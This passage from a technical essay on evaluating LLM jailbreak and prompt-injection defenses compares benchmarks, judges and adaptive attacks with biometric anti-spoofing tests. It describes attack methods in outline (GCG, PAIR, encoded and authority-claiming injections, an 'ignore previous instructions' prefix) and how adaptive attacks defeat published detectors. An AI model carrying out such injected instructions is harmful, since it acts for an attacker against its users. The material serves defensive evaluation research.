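The mean is useful when an operator knows how common each attack type is and can weight the types by frequency. It is also useful for comparing two detectors on the same types, because the evaluator can average the differences for each type. On SiW-M, the 2019 method's mean APCER was 21.2 points lower than the 2018 detector's. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a 95% interval of −4 to 47 points for that difference, which includes zero. Pairing the results by type narrows the interval to 7 to 35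 points. But the two methods had different BPCERs, so a fair comparison would repeat the calculation at equal BPCERs.

With many attack types, a lower quantile of the detection rate is less sensitive than the minimum to one odd result. The 10% quantile, for example, is the rate that the detector reaches or exceeds on 90% of types. If types are sampled at random, an evaluator needs at least 29 of them before even the lowest detection rate in the test is a 95% lower confidence bound on that quantile. With SiW-M's 13 types, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the detector reaches or exceeds the lowest rate on about 79% of types, which is too few to treat that rate as the 10% quantile.

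## What common LLM security benchmarks measure instead

Developers of language models and prompt attack defenses rarely publish an APCER for each withheld attack type. They usually publish an attack success rate (ASR) on a public benchmark, which is a shared set of tasks, attacks and scoring rules. Benchmarks differ in their targets, their definitions of success and what a defense may train on.

### Jailbreak benchmarks

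*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses, using 510 harmful behaviours such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that get the model to show the intended behaviour. A fine-tuned model judges most of the answers. A keystroke recorder full of bugs still counts as a success, because otherwise a model could look safe just by programming badly.

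HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and developers may not tune a defense on the test behaviours. This keeps the test requests out of development, but not the attack methods. Developers can train a defense on strings that GCG optimized for one set of requests, then test it on strings that GCG optimized for another.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested their own defense, a model fine-tuned against a constantly updated pool of GCG attacks. GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The training also helped against every other attack method, but less against methods unlike GCG, such as PAIR. This was in effect a small test on withheld attack types, which HarmBench doesn't require.

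*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) paired each of 100 harmful requests with a benign request on the same topic. It tested defenses by reusing the prompts that each attack had produced for the undefended model. The table shows the attack success rates on Vicuna, an open model of the time. SmoothLLM queries the model with randomly altered copies of the prompt, the perplexity filter blocks improbable text, and Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains. The scores are dated, but they show how much the results depend on the choice of attacks.

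| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Handwritten template | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| Template plus random search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |
| **Mean** | 82% | 50% | 62.5% | 10.5% |
| **Worst attack** | 90% | 73% | 90% | 24% |

On GCG alone, the perplexity filter would have ranked first of the three defenses and Erase-and-Check last. Across all four attacks, Erase-and-Check is clearly the best and the filter is the worst. Chao and colleagues warn that reused prompts give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

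JailbreakBench uses its benign requests as a loose check for over-refusal, flagging a defense only if it refuses more than 90% of them. Llama-2 refused over 60% even with no added defense. Two of the four attacks never succeeded against Llama-2, but it refused so many benign requests that this doesn't show it recognised the attacks. JailbreakBench also publishes its attack prompts and suggests them as training data, so a later defense may have been trained on the same attacks used to test it.

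### Prompt injection benchmarks

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers about code. An attack succeeds if the model's response carries out the planted instruction. BIPIA checks this with fixed rules, a judge model or a language detector, depending on the attack.

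BIPIA keeps 25 of its 50 attack types for the test set, but its types describe what the attacker wants, such as distracting the model from its task or promoting a scam. The training and test attacks appear at the same three positions in the text. A defense fine-tuned on the training half had an ASR near zero, which is good evidence that it resists new goals but weak evidence that it resists new techniques. BIPIA's headline ASR also weights each task by its number of prompts, so summarization counts three times as much as code.

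Open-Prompt-Injection comes from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023). It draws both the user's task and the attacker's task from the same seven language tasks, and an attack succeeds if the model performs the attacker's task. It tests five attack strategies against ten defenses.

Two other benchmarks test attacks on agents, which are models that can use tools. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool or, for data theft, if it both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker. The main attack success rate (ASR) excludes malformed outputs. *InjecAgent* reports direct harm and data theft separately, which again divides attacks by goal.

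InjecAgent's base version inserts the attacker's instruction unchanged, and a second version adds a fixed phrase before it telling the agent to ignore previous instructions. The 1,054 cases therefore cover many attacker requests but very few attack methods. Adding the phrase raised GPT-4's attack success rate from 23.6% to 47.0% but lowered Claude-2's from 11.4% to 3.4%, so a different phrase could have changed how the agents ranked.

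AgentDojo runs agents through longer tasks in four simulated environments. It has 629 attack cases but only five ways of phrasing the injection. It also records whether the agent completes the user's own task, so an agent that does nothing would not score well overall.

By 2026, benchmarks were using longer documents and more realistic attacks. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) puts injections in papers under review, CVs, code changes and email threads, most of them thousands of tokens long, and reports results by attack and by scenario. One defended model, MetaSecAlign 8B, had an ASR close to 0% on earlier benchmarks. Its ASR was 100% on LongPIBench's synthetic papers, where the documents were new but the attack only combined well-known tricks.

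LongPIBench also shows what a benchmark misses when it lacks one attack. In email summaries, five older attacks each succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B between 20% and 25% of the time, while a message that claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded 70% of the time. LongPIBench also includes a control with no attack, in which the same model approved 13% of code changes. An ASR of 33% on that task therefore means the injection raised approvals by about 20 points.

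*PIArena* (Geng, Yin et al., 2026) is a platform on which researchers can combine any attack, defense and dataset. An attacker might want the model to show a phishing link or falsely tell the user that their subscription has expired. PIArena reports both ASR and utility, which is how well the model does the user's task. It can also rewrite attacks in response to a defense. Geng and colleagues found that defenses that did well on some tasks often failed on others.

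### How the benchmarks compare with biometric tests

| Benchmark | What it tests | Results divided by | Benign side | What it withholds from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Model | Attack method, kind of harm | None in the ASR | Requests |
| JailbreakBench | Model, with or without a defense | Attack method | Refusals of 100 benign requests | Nothing |
| BIPIA | Model in an application | Task, attacker's goal, position | Quality of ordinary work | Half of the attacker's goals |
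| Open-Prompt-Injection | Model, with or without a defense | Attack strategy, task | Quality of ordinary work | Nothing |
| InjecAgent | Agent | Attacker's goal | None in the ASR | Nothing |
| AgentDojo | Agent | Environment, task | User tasks completed | Nothing |
| LongPIBench | Model, with or without a defense | Attack method, scenario | Attacker's outcome without an attack | Nothing |
| PIArena | Model with a defense | Attack method, dataset | Quality of work on clean text | Nothing, though some attacks adapt |
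| Biometric practice | Detector | Attack type | BPCER | Each attack type in turn |

All eight benchmarks report ASR for a whole system, while biometric tests report APCER for the detector. Several benchmarks give enough detail to identify the most successful attack method, but developers often quote only the mean or pooled figure. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, rank models by mean ASR, although every model in their results did badly against at least one attack.

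The bigger difference is that developers are free to train on these attacks, most of which are public and fixed. A low attack success rate (ASR) in 2026 on a benchmark from 2023 may therefore mean that the defense works against attacks in general, or only that it has learned to recognize that benchmark's phrases.

### Which attacks the benchmarks leave out

Iyer and colleagues checked which kinds of attack three public benchmarks cover. They drew up a grid of four targets and six techniques, then placed each benchmark on it based on its documentation.

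| Technique | Bypassing safety rules | Hijacking tools | Stealing information | Disrupting service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | HarmBench (partly) | – | – | – |
| Persuasion and deception | HarmBench | – | – | – |
| Obfuscation | HarmBench | – | – | – |
| Images, audio or video | HarmBench (partly) | – | – | – |
| Indirect injection | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
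| Manipulating model internals | – | – | – | – |

The three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover 6 of the 24 cells. The jailbreak benchmarks JailbreakBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT add no further cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same cells, and HarmBench shares none with them. Iyer and colleagues incorrectly write that the three main benchmarks have no overlapping cells.

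The share of cells covered also depends on which rows the grid includes. Without the row for manipulating model internals, which often requires access that a person writing prompts does not have, the benchmarks cover 6 of 20 cells. Weighting each cell by the number of attack types it holds raises coverage to about 80%, because researchers have studied the covered cells most. Iyer and colleagues reject that measure because they consider research attention a poor guide to danger.

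By their count, no published attack type belongs in the grid's cell for stealing information by indirect injection, yet two benchmarks test it.

The audit also leaves out BIPIA, Open-Prompt-Injection, LongPIBench and PIArena, some of which would probably fill empty cells. For example, PIArena's injections can make a model report a fake database failure, and Iyer and colleagues list simulated failures as a form of service disruption.

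A benchmark that judges only a model's answers can miss attacks. One published attack, for example, makes reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly.

A covered cell also doesn't show that a defense can handle attacks it wasn't trained on. If developers can download every attack in that cell, good coverage may make it harder to find an attack the defense hasn't seen. The empty cells are a good place to look for attack types to withhold.

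### Attack success and detector errors

ASR is the counterpart of the biometric IAPAR, since an attack has to get through the whole system. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) shows how a detector's misses turn into an ASR. The researchers ran their detector on BIPIA's texts, gave the model only the texts it had not flagged, and divided the successful attacks by all attacks. In other words,

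ASR = APCER × share of missed attacks that succeed

The second factor can hide a bad detector. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 plainly worded and 50 encoded injections. The detector catches every plain one and misses every encoded one, so its pooled APCER is 50%. The model behind it is poor at decoding and follows only 5 of the encoded attacks, so the ASR is 5%. If the operator then switches to a model that decodes well and follows 40 of them, the ASR rises to 40% even though the detector is the same.

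A more capable model can also be better at following an attacker's instructions. In 2023, Yi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between capability and ASR across 25 models. An operator who plans to upgrade the model should therefore look at the detector's APCER for each attack type as well as the current ASR.

Detector error rates have the opposite weakness. They count an attack as missed even if the model would have refused it or the application would have blocked the action. An injected instruction to transfer money poses little risk to an operator whose agent cannot send money. Attack success rate (ASR) accounts for refusals, blocked actions and the agent's permissions, and it can also be used to compare a detector, a fine-tuned model and a restricted set of tools.

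False alarms are harder to see in a system-level score. In PIArena, a flagged document gets a standard refusal, which lowers utility just as a poor answer from the model does. A utility of 80% could therefore mean that the detector flagged a fifth of clean documents or that the model did mediocre work on all of them. Recording the detector's decision alongside the final answer would distinguish these cases with almost no extra work.

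### Text that silently disappears

A model can also avoid obeying an injection by dropping the text that contains it. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model translating product reviews into Spanish, where one review tells the reader to ignore the others and call the product terrible. A faithful translation would include that sentence. A model that leaves it out has also resisted the instruction, so both outputs would get the same score under an ordinary attack success rate.

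SecFid measures security, the share of embedded instructions that the model doesn't carry out, and fidelity, the share whose content it keeps. It can measure fidelity only if the embedded text affects the correct answer. In one task, the model has to list the universities in a document, and Hermon and colleagues insert a question about which state Stanford is in. If the model answers the question, it says "California". If it treats the question as part of the document's text, it adds Stanford to its list, and if it ignores the question, it leaves Stanford out.

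They tested 48 configurations on 1,168 examples. The table shows a few of them.

| Configuration | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Defensive Tokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |

The last two defenses look almost equally good on security, but they handle embedded text differently. In 574 examples where the undefended model obeyed the embedded text, the SecAlign version processed that text as data in 54% and dropped it in 37%. With Defensive Tokens, the model processed it as data in 27% and dropped it in 60%.

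Fidelity matters for tests on withheld attack types because a model can resist a new type by dropping anything that looks like an instruction. Akhi's detector similarly learned to flag all encoded text. An evaluator should therefore report both fidelity and ASR for each withheld type.

How much fidelity matters depends on the application. A translation service has to keep the suspicious sentence, while an agent that makes payments may be better off without it. Training can also improve the trade-off between fidelity and security. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model to prefer processing embedded text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On an editing task not included in that training, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, while security stayed at about 99%. They tested only one model and withheld a task, rather than an attack type, from training.

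### Judging whether a jailbreak worked

ASR also depends on how attacks are judged to have succeeded. This is usually easy for a tool call, but for a jailbreak, a judge has to read the answer and decide whether it really provides what the attacker asked for. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under an older scoring method, changing the number of tokens the model generated could change the ASR by up to 30%.

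*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judging methods on the same 330 answers from GPT-4o-mini, produced with 11 jailbreak methods and with outright refusals removed. An answer was labelled a success only if it showed an understanding of the harmful request and answered it completely. We can calculate how many answers each judging method would have counted as successes from the reported precision and recall.

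| Judging method | Share counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' labels | 22% |
| Refusal keywords plus LlamaGuard | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | About 8% |
| JailMeter | 22% |
| HarmBench criteria, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 34% |
| HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier | 35% |
| PastTense's judge | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% |

The same answers could therefore produce an ASR of 0% or 92%, depending on the scoring method. Accuracy figures partly obscure this difference, because most of the attacks had failed and the method that found no successes was still right 77.9% of the time.

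JailMeter splits an answer into pieces, keeps those relevant to the original request, and repeats the selection until it stops improving. A model then judges the remaining text. This helps because many jailbreaks wrap the answer in a story, code or other material that confuses a judge. JailMeter's judgments matched the labels 97.3% of the time, but those labels follow the same definition of success that Huang and colleagues built into JailMeter. HarmBench counts incomplete attempts as successes, so some of its apparent errors come from using a different definition.

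The choice of judge can also distort a comparison between attack types. If a judge often mistakes harmless answers in code for successful attacks, attacks that use code will seem more successful than they are. An evaluator who reports attack success rate by type should have people check a sample of answers from each type. Detector tests avoid this problem because the labels are for inputs rather than answers, although someone still has to decide which inputs are attacks.

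### What "out-of-distribution" meant for PromptGuard

Some developers do report how a detector performs on unfamiliar data. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) presented Meta's PromptGuard and reported that it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, on a separate set of real prompts. They called this set completely "out-of-distribution" because none of it was in the training data.

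Read narrowly, the claim is that PromptGuard was not trained on those prompts or on the rest of that dataset. Testing on a separate dataset is better than testing on a random split of the training data, but the attacks could still use techniques or templates from other training sources, or even be near-copies of prompts in them. Wan and colleagues don't describe withholding any technique, and they say PromptGuard is designed to flag prompts such as those containing "a known jailbreaking technique". The 97.5% is therefore best read as a result on a new dataset, and it doesn't show how well PromptGuard detects unseen attack types.

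They also don't explain how they chose the threshold. If they used the test prompts to choose it, even the result on a new dataset is inflated.

The figure was lower in their second test, where PromptGuard caught 71.4% of indirect injections at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The benign examples were the same texts with the injection removed, which controls well for the surrounding text. But the test doesn't show whether PromptGuard would also flag a harmless instruction in the same place.

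A false-alarm rate of 3.9% would also be too high for most uses. In the earlier example of a million prompts with 100 attacks, PromptGuard would catch about 97 attacks and raise about 39,000 false alarms. In Li and Liu's tests the same year, it flagged 73.2% of ordinary benign prompts, so even the 3.9% rate did not hold on other data. Its successor, PromptGuard 2, raised far fewer false alarms in Fomin's comparison but caught fewer than half of the jailbreaks. Wan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning PromptGuard on an application's own prompts before using it.

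A developer who describes a test as "out-of-distribution" should say what was new: the prompts, the source, the attack technique, the language or the date. A detector can pass a test of one and fail a test of another.

### Adding a track for withheld attack types

Existing benchmarks could add such a test without starting again. JailbreakBench already stores the name of the attack method with each prompt, and PIArena keeps attacks separate from datasets, so its organisers could withhold an attack while leaving every document in training. A track might work as follows:

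1. The organisers group the attacks by technique and publish the groups before anyone submits a defense.
2. Developers submit code that trains their defense. The organisers run it once for each group, leaving that group out of the training and validation data.
3. Detectors get a common set of benign prompts for setting the threshold, with the same permitted BPCER for everyone.
4. The organisers test each version on the withheld group, on new examples of the other groups, and on benign prompts in the form of the withheld attack.
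5. They publish the APCER for each group and the BPCER for each detector. For whole systems, they publish ASR, utility and fidelity by group. The worst group appears beside the mean.
6. They keep a few further attack types secret for finished products that developers won't retrain, and replace them after each round.

For a finished product, the results should still say that earlier exposure is unknown. The developer may have come across the secret types independently.

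Benchmark designers have good reasons to use fixed, public test sets. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work on automated jailbreaks, which made the results almost impossible to compare. Testing every defense on the same public set makes the results comparable. Chao and colleagues list withheld attack prompts among the reasons jailbreak research is hard to reproduce, and a secret test set would bring that problem back. Publishing the secret attacks after each round of testing would let others check the results, but the organisers would then need new attacks for the next round.

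Computing time is a serious objection to testing fine-tuned models this way. Mazeika and colleagues' defense took 16 hours to train on eight high-end processors, so training it five times, with a different attack group withheld each time, would take 80 hours. GCG then needs about 20 minutes on one processor to produce a single attack on a small model. Attacks for 100 requests would take 33 hours for each trained version, or about a week for all five. Small detectors and fixed attack prompts need much less computing time, so a benchmark could begin with those.

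The existing benchmarks are also more realistic. An operator of an email agent wants to know whether an attacker can make it send private files, and AgentDojo comes closer to answering that than a list of APCERs. A fixed set of known attacks is also useful for checking whether an update has weakened a defense. A withheld-type track would be most useful as an addition to these benchmarks, run on the same tasks, so that readers could compare a defense's ASR on attack types it trained on with its ASR on types it did not.

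## Attackers who adapt, and the limits of the biometric comparison

A withheld attack type is new to the detector, but nobody designed it to defeat that detector. An adaptive attacker would study the few prompts the detector misses and write more like them. The detector might then miss most of that attacker's prompts.

Some security researchers conclude that results on fixed attacks have very little value, whether or not the defense was trained on those attacks. Two studies from 2025 provide good evidence for this conclusion.

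### Published defenses under adaptive attack

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that evaluators should test a defense against both existing attacks and attacks adapted to it, and should check how well the protected model does ordinary tasks. They retested StruQ and SecAlign, two of the fine-tuned defenses that had learned shortcuts. On Open-Prompt-Injection, the automated attack GCG scored 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign, where 1 means the model always did the attacker's task. Versions of GCG adapted to each defense scored 1.00 and 0.46. The model's score on ordinary tasks also fell, from 0.65 without a defense to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign.

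Each GCG figure comes from only 50 cases, but the differences are large. StruQ's developers had reported a GCG score of 0.04 from tests that mainly used a single injected request. Much of the problem therefore came from the narrow original test and existed before anyone tailored the attack to the defense.

Jia and colleagues also adapted an attack to Attention Tracker, which detects attacks from a model's attention patterns. The detector had caught every existing attack on the same benchmark with no false alarms. It missed between 66% and 96% of the adapted attacks, depending on how much of the injected text the attack could change. Every attack that got past the detector also made the model do the attacker's task.

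Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. A simple handwritten attack scored 0.06 against SecAlign before adaptation and 0.04 after it. Someone who had tried only that adaptation could have concluded, wrongly, that SecAlign resists adaptive attackers.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, using the method they thought most likely to work against each. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned model, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with theirs. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against three detectors, including ProtectAI's and PromptGuard, and 71% succeeded against PIGuard.

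They also ran a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time.

These attackers had a lot of computing power, and the search against detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, rather than how hard it was to break. They also used different benchmarks for different defenses, so the figures can't be used to rank the defenses.

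Adaptive attacks can succeed on cases their makers did not practise on. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a test of an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Red-teamers developed attacks on some user tasks and tested them on others. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. They also worked in three environments they were not designed for.

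### Fixed and adaptive tests side by side in 2026

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defenses with AgentDojo's fixed attack and with an automated attacker that had six rounds to revise each injection. The attacker had no information about which defense was in place and used only the success rate of each version to guide its revisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with the automated one, and against ProtectAI's detector from 7.2% to 15.4%. Both detectors also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half.

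Defenses that restrict what the agent may do resisted attacks better. CaMeL, which tracks where information came from and limits where it can go, was the most effective overall, though it usually impaired ordinary tasks the most. These results are encouraging, but the attacker was fairly weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test for such defenses, in which the attacker knows the policy the defense enforces.

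*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap. Fixed attacks had low success rates against defenses including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

Developers have also begun to publish both kinds of result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a fixed benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a coding test with an automated attacker, and a browser test with attacks by professional red-teamers. The table shows results for four models using extended thinking, without additional safeguards.

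| Model | Fixed benchmark: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Coding: scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Browser: scenarios broken within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the four models on the fixed benchmark and the strongest on the other two tests. However, the tests cover different kinds of tasks, so adaptation may not explain the change in ranking.

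Anthropic calls the coding and browser tests adaptive, but the coding attacker had practised on earlier models before these tests. The browser attacks in Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) come from testing Claude Opus 4.7. If the earlier card used the same attacks, they may have been better suited to Opus 4.8 than to Sonnet 5. To interpret any "adaptive" result, readers need to know which system the attacker adapted to.

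The later card also shows that a fixed benchmark can quickly become outdated. After Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the test conditions, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

*A Red Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4 8 Models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, compared fixed and adaptive jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Fixed attacks that disguise the request hardly ever worked, but the strongest adaptive search succeeded on 11.5% of harmful requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of those to Fable 5. Both models would have looked nearly perfect in a test that used only known disguises.

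### Why test withheld types at all?

A failed adaptive attack proves little, which is a reason to keep testing on withheld attack types even given these results. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, tried an existing adaptive attack tool on its models. For most combinations of model and defense, the tool never had a successful attack to learn from. The paper treats this as a failure of the test and claims resistance only to fixed attacks.

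Even thousands of failed attacks may reflect the attacker's limits. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an output filter that leaked no secrets in 15,000 adaptive attacks, while every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. If the attacks were independent random draws, the 95% upper bound on the filter's leak rate would be about 0.02%. But they all came from one automated attacker, so the bound doesn't apply to a better attacker. Willison (2026) makes the same point about a case in which 6,000 injection attempts failed.

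Either kind of test can therefore show that a defense is inadequate, but not that it is secure. Testing on withheld attack types often reveals a failure with much less effort than an adaptive attack. Akhi's detector missed 82% of encoded attacks when its training data included none. An attacker could have used a published encoding against it without searching for a new attack. Retraining on encodings would close that gap, but the 82% miss rate would still refute a claim that the training method prepares a detector for unfamiliar types.

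A withheld-type test is also repeatable. Two teams with the same prompts, training data and random seeds should get nearly the same APCERs, so if a later version does better, the detector must have changed. The results of an adaptive test also depend on the attacker. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier automated attacks the same number of runs as their own, and the best of the four succeeded against PIGuard 18.1% of the time, while their own succeeded 28.0% of the time. A defense could therefore seem to get worse from one year to the next only because the attacker had improved.

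A table of APCERs by attack type shows developers which types their defense misses most often. An adaptive attacker has no reason to look for other weaknesses after finding one it can exploit, so a developer who sees only its successful attacks may fix the weakness that was easiest to exploit and leave the rest.

### How far the biometric methods carry over

Biometric testing developed around attackers who have to make an object and present it to a sensor. Prompt attackers face few of those constraints.

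A convincing silicone mask takes money and skill to make, while copying a prompt takes almost none of either. Per-type error rates can still be used unchanged for prompt attacks, and evaluators can easily write hundreds of distinct prompts per type, whereas SiW-M had about 74 videos per type. The worst type should get more weight, however, because little keeps attackers from using any particular type of text.

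Speed matters even more than cost. ISO/IEC warn that tests of anti-spoofing systems often can't be automated, partly because testers can't easily record and replay the signals from the systems' extra sensors. But a program can send thousands of prompts to a language model in an afternoon. An error rate per attempt therefore doesn't measure the attacker's overall chance of success, so evaluators also need the chance of at least one success within a stated number of attempts.

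They should measure that chance directly, because the formula for independent attempts can be far off. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would have broken about 27 of them, but they broke only 13. CAISI found that the average success rate on five malicious tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25, whereas the formula would have predicted almost 100%. Attacks succeed immediately on some tasks but fail repeatedly on others. The formula could instead underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who learns from each failure.

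Benign prompts also vary much more than live irises do. Live irises are similar enough that Sharma and colleagues could train a detector on genuine irises alone, with mixed results. Benign prompts include anything a person might reasonably write, in any language, so that approach will probably fail for a general assistant. It might work for an application with narrow inputs, such as a form that accepts only order numbers. BPCER also applies to prompts, but evaluators have to measure it separately on several kinds of benign prompt.

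Whether a piece of text is an attack can depend on who wrote it, whereas a silicone mask is a fake whoever wears it. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, "email the report to Sam" is harmless if the user wrote it and an attack if a stranger added it. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard let 54.2% of injections succeed on tasks like this, where outside content determines the action, compared with 17.3% on tasks that the user had fully specified. A detector that reads only the text can't be scored sensibly on such attacks, so the evaluator has to test the whole system, including its record of who wrote what.

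Laboratories can't make identical physical fakes, which is one reason ISO/IEC don't promise reproducible error rates, but anyone can copy a prompt exactly. Evaluators of prompt attack defenses can therefore withhold attack types and report errors by type just as biometric evaluators do, and their results should be easier to reproduce. Because prompts are easy to copy, attacks also end up in training data, including pretraining data that evaluators can't inspect.

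Biometric and prompt attackers both vary in how much they see of the detector's response. Someone wearing a mask at a staffed border crossing learns the result but risks arrest, while someone with a stolen phone can try in private. ISO/IEC count the degree of supervision as part of the attack type. Evaluators of prompt defenses can adapt this idea, and should state whether the attacker sees nothing, the final outcome, the detector's decision or its score. An attacker who hides text in a web page may see only whether the agent took the intended action. If anyone can download the detector, an attacker can study every score offline.

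Prompt attacks also spread more easily than fake fingers. A recipe for a fake finger can circulate online, but each attacker still has to make the finger, while a working prompt only has to be pasted. A single poisoned web page can reach every agent that reads it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models and broke every model at least once. Certain families of attack often transferred between models and scenarios. An average weighted by how common each attack type was last month can therefore become inaccurate within days.

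In that competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A fixed test set built from attacks that worked on weak models will therefore tend to make a strong model look safer than it is.

### Rating attacks by effort

Biometric testing also accounts for attackers who adapt. ISO/IEC 30107-3 provides for iterative testing, in which testers can revise the recipe for a fake to find versions that work. Evaluators then rate the attack potential of the successful fakes by the effort and expertise they required.

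A rating for prompt attacks could be based on the time, skill, access and number of queries an attack requires. The limits in this table are examples, and an evaluator would have to set the actual limits for each application.

| | Low effort | Moderate effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find a working attack | Under an hour | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Skill | Copies published prompts | Runs and adjusts a public attack tool | Designs an attack for this defense |
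| Access | Final outcome | Detector's decision on each input | Detector's scores or a full copy |
| Queries to the defended system | Up to 10 | Up to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |

An attack's level is the highest it reaches in any row. For each level, the evaluator then reports the highest success rate among attacks at or below that level, as biometric testers do with the APCER at a given attack potential. Suppose a defense lets through 2% of attacks at low effort, 30% at moderate effort and 90% at high effort. That defense might be good enough for a recipe chatbot, but not for an agent that pays invoices.

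The access row depends on the product. Anyone can download PIGuard, so getting a full copy counts as low effort, while getting a copy of a company's private detector might require a break-in.

Prompt attacks also need separate ratings for discovery and reuse. An expert may need two weeks to find a prompt that gets past a defense, but once it is public, a stranger can paste it in seconds. The prompt's reuse rating is then low in every row. A mask never becomes that easy to reuse, because the next attacker still has to make one.

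Skill ratings will also become outdated quickly. When the attacker model in the AI4I study succeeded, it usually did so within one or two revisions and without any human expert. Anyone with a subscription to an AI model may soon be able to do work that once required a specialist, so evaluators should repeat the ratings whenever much better models appear.

Nasr and colleagues would probably object to effort ratings. They argue that a defense doesn't provide real security if an attacker can overcome it with a fixed amount of ordinary computing, such as a cluster of processors running for a day. That is the right standard for a system that could do irreversible harm. But if nearly every defense can eventually be broken, effort ratings help an operator choose between one that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes a month, which a verdict of "broken" can't do. Nasr and colleagues themselves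 accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a defense that fails one of them may not need one that takes more work. The threshold and settings should stay the same throughout, and every result should be reported with the BPCER or the effect on ordinary tasks.

| Test | What a good result supports | What a bad result supports |
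|---|---|---|
| New examples of familiar types | The defense catches these known types at this false-alarm rate | Even copied attacks get through |
| One type withheld, then related types together, with benign prompts in the same form | This training method caught these types without examples of them | The method needs examples of the types it missed |
| Whole datasets withheld, then later attacks | Performance held on these sources and up to this date | The defense depends on familiar sources, or is going out of date |
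| An automated adaptive attack with few queries that sees only outcomes | This tool had little success with this budget | An attacker with modest resources can get through |
| Experts and strong tools, with full knowledge of the defense | These attackers had little success with this much time and access | A determined attacker can get through |

For the last two tests, the evaluator should first run the same attack on the system without the defense. AutoDojo's attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, so its lower rates against the defended agent are evidence that the defense helped. If an attack also fails on the undefended system, the attack is weak or the model resists it on its own, so the test gives no evidence that the defense works.

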